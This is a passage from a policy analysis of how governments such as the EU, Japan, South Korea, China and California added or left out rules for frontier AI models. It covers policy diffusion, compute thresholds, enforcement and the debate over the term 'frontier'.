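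Safety organisations are more likely to have supplied the framing itself. The Future of Life Institute campaigned for the EU's model rules, and some of the same scientists helped write the Beijing statement on red lines and plan Singapore's research conference. People in this circle also thought about which terms would work. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares six terms and recommends "frontier AI" for the most advanced models at a given moment. The circle is small and includes people who study influence. Wei and colleagues thank both Markus Anderljung, the lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute for conversations and comments.

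Japan is the closest case to an experiment, because several of the same advisers were involved when it left out a frontier tier in 2025 and when it outlined one in 2026. Their beliefs cannot explain the change, but they help explain why Japan had an existing idea to return to when officials became alarmed about cyberattacks.

### Copying

Under a standard definition from Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), policy diffusion occurs when a government's decisions are "systematically conditioned by prior policy choices made in other countries". A researcher should first assume that each government decided independently, then show that domestic conditions cannot explain the timing. A shock that affects many countries, such as a change in world prices, can also make them act at the same time. Gilardi (2016) points out that diffusion is a process, and that policies growing more alike is only one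 possible result.

Simmons and colleagues distinguish four mechanisms, and the AI cases contain some of them but not others.

| Mechanism | How it works | Evidence in the AI cases |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | A powerful state pushes weaker ones to adopt its policy | Almost none; in 2023 the US government lobbied the EU for weaker rules |
| Competition | Governments adjust their rules to attract business | Mostly against frontier rules, as when France, Germany and Italy resisted them |
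| Learning | Officials study what happened elsewhere | Japan's working group compared foreign thresholds and discussed how they might become outdated |
| Emulation | Governments adopt what respected peers have adopted | California repeated the wording of a federal threshold |

The EU's recital on "international approaches" and Japan's stated aim of matching foreign rules also point to copying. China is the best counterexample because it left the foreign thresholds out of its risk grades.

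*The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) studied antismoking rules in the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000 and found evidence of learning, competition, imitation and coercion. It also found that imitation faded sooner than the other effects, and that larger cities learned more and imitated less. By analogy, Singapore's small size should have made it the most likely imitator of the countries here, but it has copied no threshold. The analogy is loose because a small city can enforce a smoking ban in its own restaurants, whereas Singapore cannot easily enforce a rule on a laboratory in California.

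If countries were copying US rules for compatibility, the copying should also have weakened once the US dropped those rules. But after President Trump repealed the federal reporting rules in January 2025, the EU kept its threshold and South Korea adopted the American one.

### South Korea's two sets of duties

South Korea's parliament passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, about a year after the Bletchley summit and seven months after the Seoul summit that followed it. By then, legislators could regulate uses, frontier models or both, and they chose both. *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the law as following the EU's act and Colorado's. Unlike Colorado's, which covers uses, the Korean law has separate safety duties for frontier models.

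South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026. According to *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for exporters from the US International Trade Administration, companies must tell users about generative AI and label realistic synthetic content. Operators of "high-impact" AI, such as systems that screen loan applicants, must manage risks, arrange human oversight and be able to explain results. A separate duty to identify, assess and reduce risks applies to large-scale advanced AI.

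That last duty can apply when a system's training took more than 10^26 operations, but the criteria also include state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad effect on fundamental rights. Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* notes that one system can fall under both the high-performance and the high-impact rules. A very large model that screens loan applicants could therefore be subject to both, while a small one would be subject only to the high-impact rules.

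The government has barely begun to enforce the law. Yoo (2025) reports in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* that the science ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties themselves. But the ministry is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, until late January 2027 or later, except after serious harm such as a death or a human rights violation. After that, officials will order a correction before they fine anyone. Digital Watch's *South Korea sets the global standard for frontier AI regulation* puts the maximum fine at 30 million won, or about $20,000. A company that can afford 10^26 operations would hardly notice the fine, although it might care about a public order. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite* argues that the decree neutralised the law by delaying its consequences and narrowing its reach.

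South Korea's threshold of 10^26 operations looks copied from the American rules, which use the same figure. Probably no Korean developer had come near it when officials set it. But officials could also have copied the EU's 10^25, which would have fitted better with a law that otherwise resembles the European one. The ministry favours what it calls minimum regulation, and the higher threshold covers fewer models. South Korea seems to have chosen the foreign number that suited its own policy, which would make both copying and domestic fit part of the explanation.

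The Korean law also shows that a government aware of both designs can combine them. But South Korea had hosted a summit on frontier AI before it legislated, so the law cannot show that the country would have created a frontier tier on its own.

### Domestic fit

Domestic institutions explain the form of the rules very well. The CAC tests chatbots' answers because it already policed online content. Japan would issue a recommendation, then an order, and only then a penalty, as it does under its privacy law. Singapore's most effective AI guidance comes from a regulator that already licenses banks.

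Ministries and legal traditions explain the timing poorly. Japan had the same ones in May 2025, when it passed a law without penalties, as in November 2026, when it outlined some. Legislators can also evidently depart from a tradition when they want to. EU product-safety law starts from a product's intended purpose and relies on national authorities, but the EU's rules for general-purpose models do neither.

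Industry can change faster than institutions, so it better explains sudden reversals. France drafted duties for suppliers in 2022 and resisted them in 2023, after Mistral's founding. This suggests that governments with a promising frontier developer will avoid frontier rules, while governments that buy their models from abroad will welcome them. France and Japan fit this prediction, but California is home to several of the leading developers and passed the clearest frontier law. Singapore doesn't fit either, because it buys its models abroad and has no such law.

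Without a prediction of this kind, domestic fit could explain either decision equally convincingly, so it did not predict the one Japan made. Japan accepted penalties in 2026, which commentators can explain by pointing to the penalties in its privacy law. If it had rejected them, commentators would have pointed to its long tradition of administrative guidance.

### The quarrel over the word "frontier"

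Some critics think the term "frontier" is itself harmful. Helfrich argues for rejecting it altogether in *The harms of terminology* (*AI and Ethics*, 2024). Schneier on Security's *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024) objects to the American history behind the metaphor, in which talk of open land waiting for settlers excused conquest and exploitation. A company that says it is exploring a frontier may likewise seem entitled to whatever it finds, including other people's data.

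Others object to the term's origin. Before the Bletchley summit, Jack Stilgoe, a British researcher on responsible innovation, complained that ministers had "let the AI industry set the agenda" and said that OpenAI had coined "frontier AI". Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023) checked the claim about OpenAI in news and journal databases and found earlier uses, many of them Chinese. In March 2018, for instance, *China Daily* used "frontier" to mean little more than "cutting-edge" when it reported that the science minister wanted experts to tackle "frontier AI-related science issues".

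The term took on its sense of danger in 2023. In July *Frontier AI Regulation* defined frontier models by the harm they might do, and three of its authors repeated the idea in a blog post with slightly different wording. By September the British government had renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce after frontier AI and was using the post's wording to define the term. Stilgoe was wrong about who first used the phrase but had a point about who gave it its new meaning, although most of the paper's authors did not work for OpenAI.

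That origin doesn't show whether the idea is good. Officials can adopt an interested party's vocabulary and still reach their own conclusions. Tencent promoted the term "deep synthesis" to protect its business, but the CAC's rules under that name covered more of the technology than Tencent probably wanted. Still, the origin is a reason to check the argument more carefully, especially the parts that would benefit the people who made it, and to ask which harms the new vocabulary leaves out.

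A more practical problem with the term is that its definitions disagree. *Frontier AI Regulation* requires that a model could be dangerous, while *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* requires only that it match or exceed the most advanced models. The difference matters as models age. Suppose a model can break into hospital networks, and a year later ten better models exist. The model is no longer at the frontier, but it can still break into a hospital that has not improved its defences. A law based on relative capability would stop covering the model at about the time more people could obtain something like it.

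### Limits of the evidence

Four governments and one comparison are too few to separate four explanations, particularly since the governments' rules are not independent. If Japan copies a threshold that South Korea copied from the United States, the three laws reflect only one original decision.

The earliest rules also predate the models a frontier tier would cover. The Commission published its draft almost two years before GPT-4, so the missing tier is not evidence that officials considered and rejected one. Japan's 2025 Act is much stronger evidence of rejection, because its drafters had a detailed proposal and left it out. This report also covers only governments whose first AI rules lacked a frontier tier, so in every case the tier necessarily came later or never came. A fair test of whether frontier rules usually come second would include governments that began with them.

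China's CAC wants to control political content, which the other governments do not regulate in the same way. The lack of a frontier tier in China's rules may therefore reflect a different goal more than a different judgement about the risk of losing control of AI.

The available documents also vary by jurisdiction. A journalist obtained documents on OpenAI's lobbying from the European Commission under freedom of information rules, but nothing comparable exists for the CAC, and OpenAI's submission to the Japanese working group is confidential. Company influence therefore looks greatest where the most evidence of it is public. Wei and colleagues studied only American policy and warn that their findings may not apply elsewhere.

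### Regulating developers, and with which instrument

The case for placing duties on developers does not depend on any particular way of doing so. The European Parliament's 2023 position had no compute threshold, and the US order of June 2026 relies on a classified test instead. A government that finds the 10^26 threshold arbitrary can therefore reject it and still accept the case for regulating developers.

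SB 53 requires large developers to follow safety frameworks they write themselves. A company knows its models best and can revise its framework faster than a legislature can amend a law, but it also decides how much to promise. A careful developer that commits to twenty specific tests is therefore easier to find in violation than one that makes vague promises. The EU's Code of Practice reduces this problem by naming four risks that every signatory must examine.

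Other regulatory tools would give the company less discretion. Officials could test models before release, as the CAC does for a different purpose, or require outside audits and quick reporting of incidents. Courts could make developers pay for damage their models cause. Each tool has drawbacks, and none follows automatically from the belief that frontier models are dangerous.

Evidence of industry influence bears more on technical choices, such as thresholds and test procedures, than on whether to regulate at all. A former congressional staffer interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that companies prefer to fight over technical details, and compared it to arguing with the military about the military's own statistics. A British think-tank expert worried that technical discussion shuts out groups with a legitimate stake in the outcome.

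Japan will have to settle such details when it defines high performance. If it relies on tests by its AI Safety Institute, the institute will need enough expert staff to interpret the results without depending on the developers.
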